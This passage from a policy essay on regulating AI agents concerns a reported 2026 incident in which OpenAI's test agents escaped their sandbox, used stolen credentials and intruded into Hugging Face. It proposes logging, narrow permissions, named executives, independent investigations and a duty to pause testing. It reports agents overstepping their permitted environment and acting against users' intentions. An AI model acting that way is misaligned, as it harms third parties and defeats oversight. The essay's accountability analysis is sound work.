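A regulator can enforce these duties only if someone can find out which agent did what. The permanent agent identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose would help, and Singapore's framework recommends something similar inside an organisation. If OpenAI's agents had carried such an identity, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact on the first day of the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

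Identification works best for agents that follow the rules, such as a shopping assistant that a website may wish to refuse. The agents that entered Hugging Face used stolen credentials and another company's hijacked sandbox, and an agent that steals a login is unlikely to identify itself. To catch agents like these, the developer itself would have to record its agents' outgoing traffic on a system the agents cannot alter.

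In 2026, OpenAI would probably never have found the Medicare break-in without logs of old runs, and Anthropic would not have found its three intrusions. But apparently nobody read the evidence of the Medicare break-in for almost two months, so a duty to keep logs should come with a duty to check them, at least for signs that an agent has contacted systems outside its task. Software can do much of that checking, and a person would only have to look at what it flags.

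Limiting permissions would have prevented harm more directly. Read-only access would have stopped the wholesaler's agents, and a confirmation request before cancelling a booking would have given Andrew a clear choice about the stranger ahead of him. But neither the wholesaler nor Andrew is a frontier developer, so the American laws and bills would not apply to them. Legislators could reach them by requiring developers to ship agents with narrow permissions that a deployer must deliberately widen. Broad access would then result from a deployer's decision, which a court could examine, rather than from a default that nobody noticed.

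A company can also name a person who answers for an agent. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would check whether a developer had given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its safety framework, but the penalties would still fall on the company. Legislators could go further and apply the rule from *Park*, which would give a named executive a personal reason to ask what the on-call staff had found. The rule excuses people who were powerless to prevent the violation. Without that defence, a company might give the title to someone with no authority, who would take the blame for a system that other people had designed, as Rafaela Vasquez did.

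### Independent investigations

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked companies in July to do more than file a report. It wants them to log cases in which their agents misbehave and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the main developers acted against their users' intentions.

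The investigators would try to find out what drove the agents, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned repairs would fix the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

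METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much shorter and narrower. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew and when. A court deciding a negligence claim would want to know that, but a company facing lawsuits is unlikely to invite outsiders to find out. LawAI quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who co-wrote the analysis of the state reporting laws, as saying that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and that mandatory reporting needs investigative powers behind it.

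Investigators with legal powers could also obtain the May messages, the advice of 27 June and the reasons for the restart. Their findings would come too late to help Hugging Face, but they would help responders at the next company recognise a message board.

### When a company may restart

None of these laws and proposals clearly states the duty most likely to have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. That duty would require a company that finds its agents outside their permitted environment to stop the test, and not to restart it until somebody with authority, preferably from outside the team running the test, has confirmed that the cause is fixed. OpenAI would then have had to stop on 27 June, when its responders saw agents moving through the network, or at the latest keep the tests closed after 5 July.

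OpenAI was running the tests to learn how dangerous its models were, so a long pause under such a rule would leave it knowing less about those dangers while its researchers continued training. The pause could apply only to tests that switch off safeguards or give agents hacking tools. A company that badly wanted the results would have a strong reason to repair its sandbox properly.

The rule appears practical, since Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations in July before it knew whether any of its models had broken into anything.
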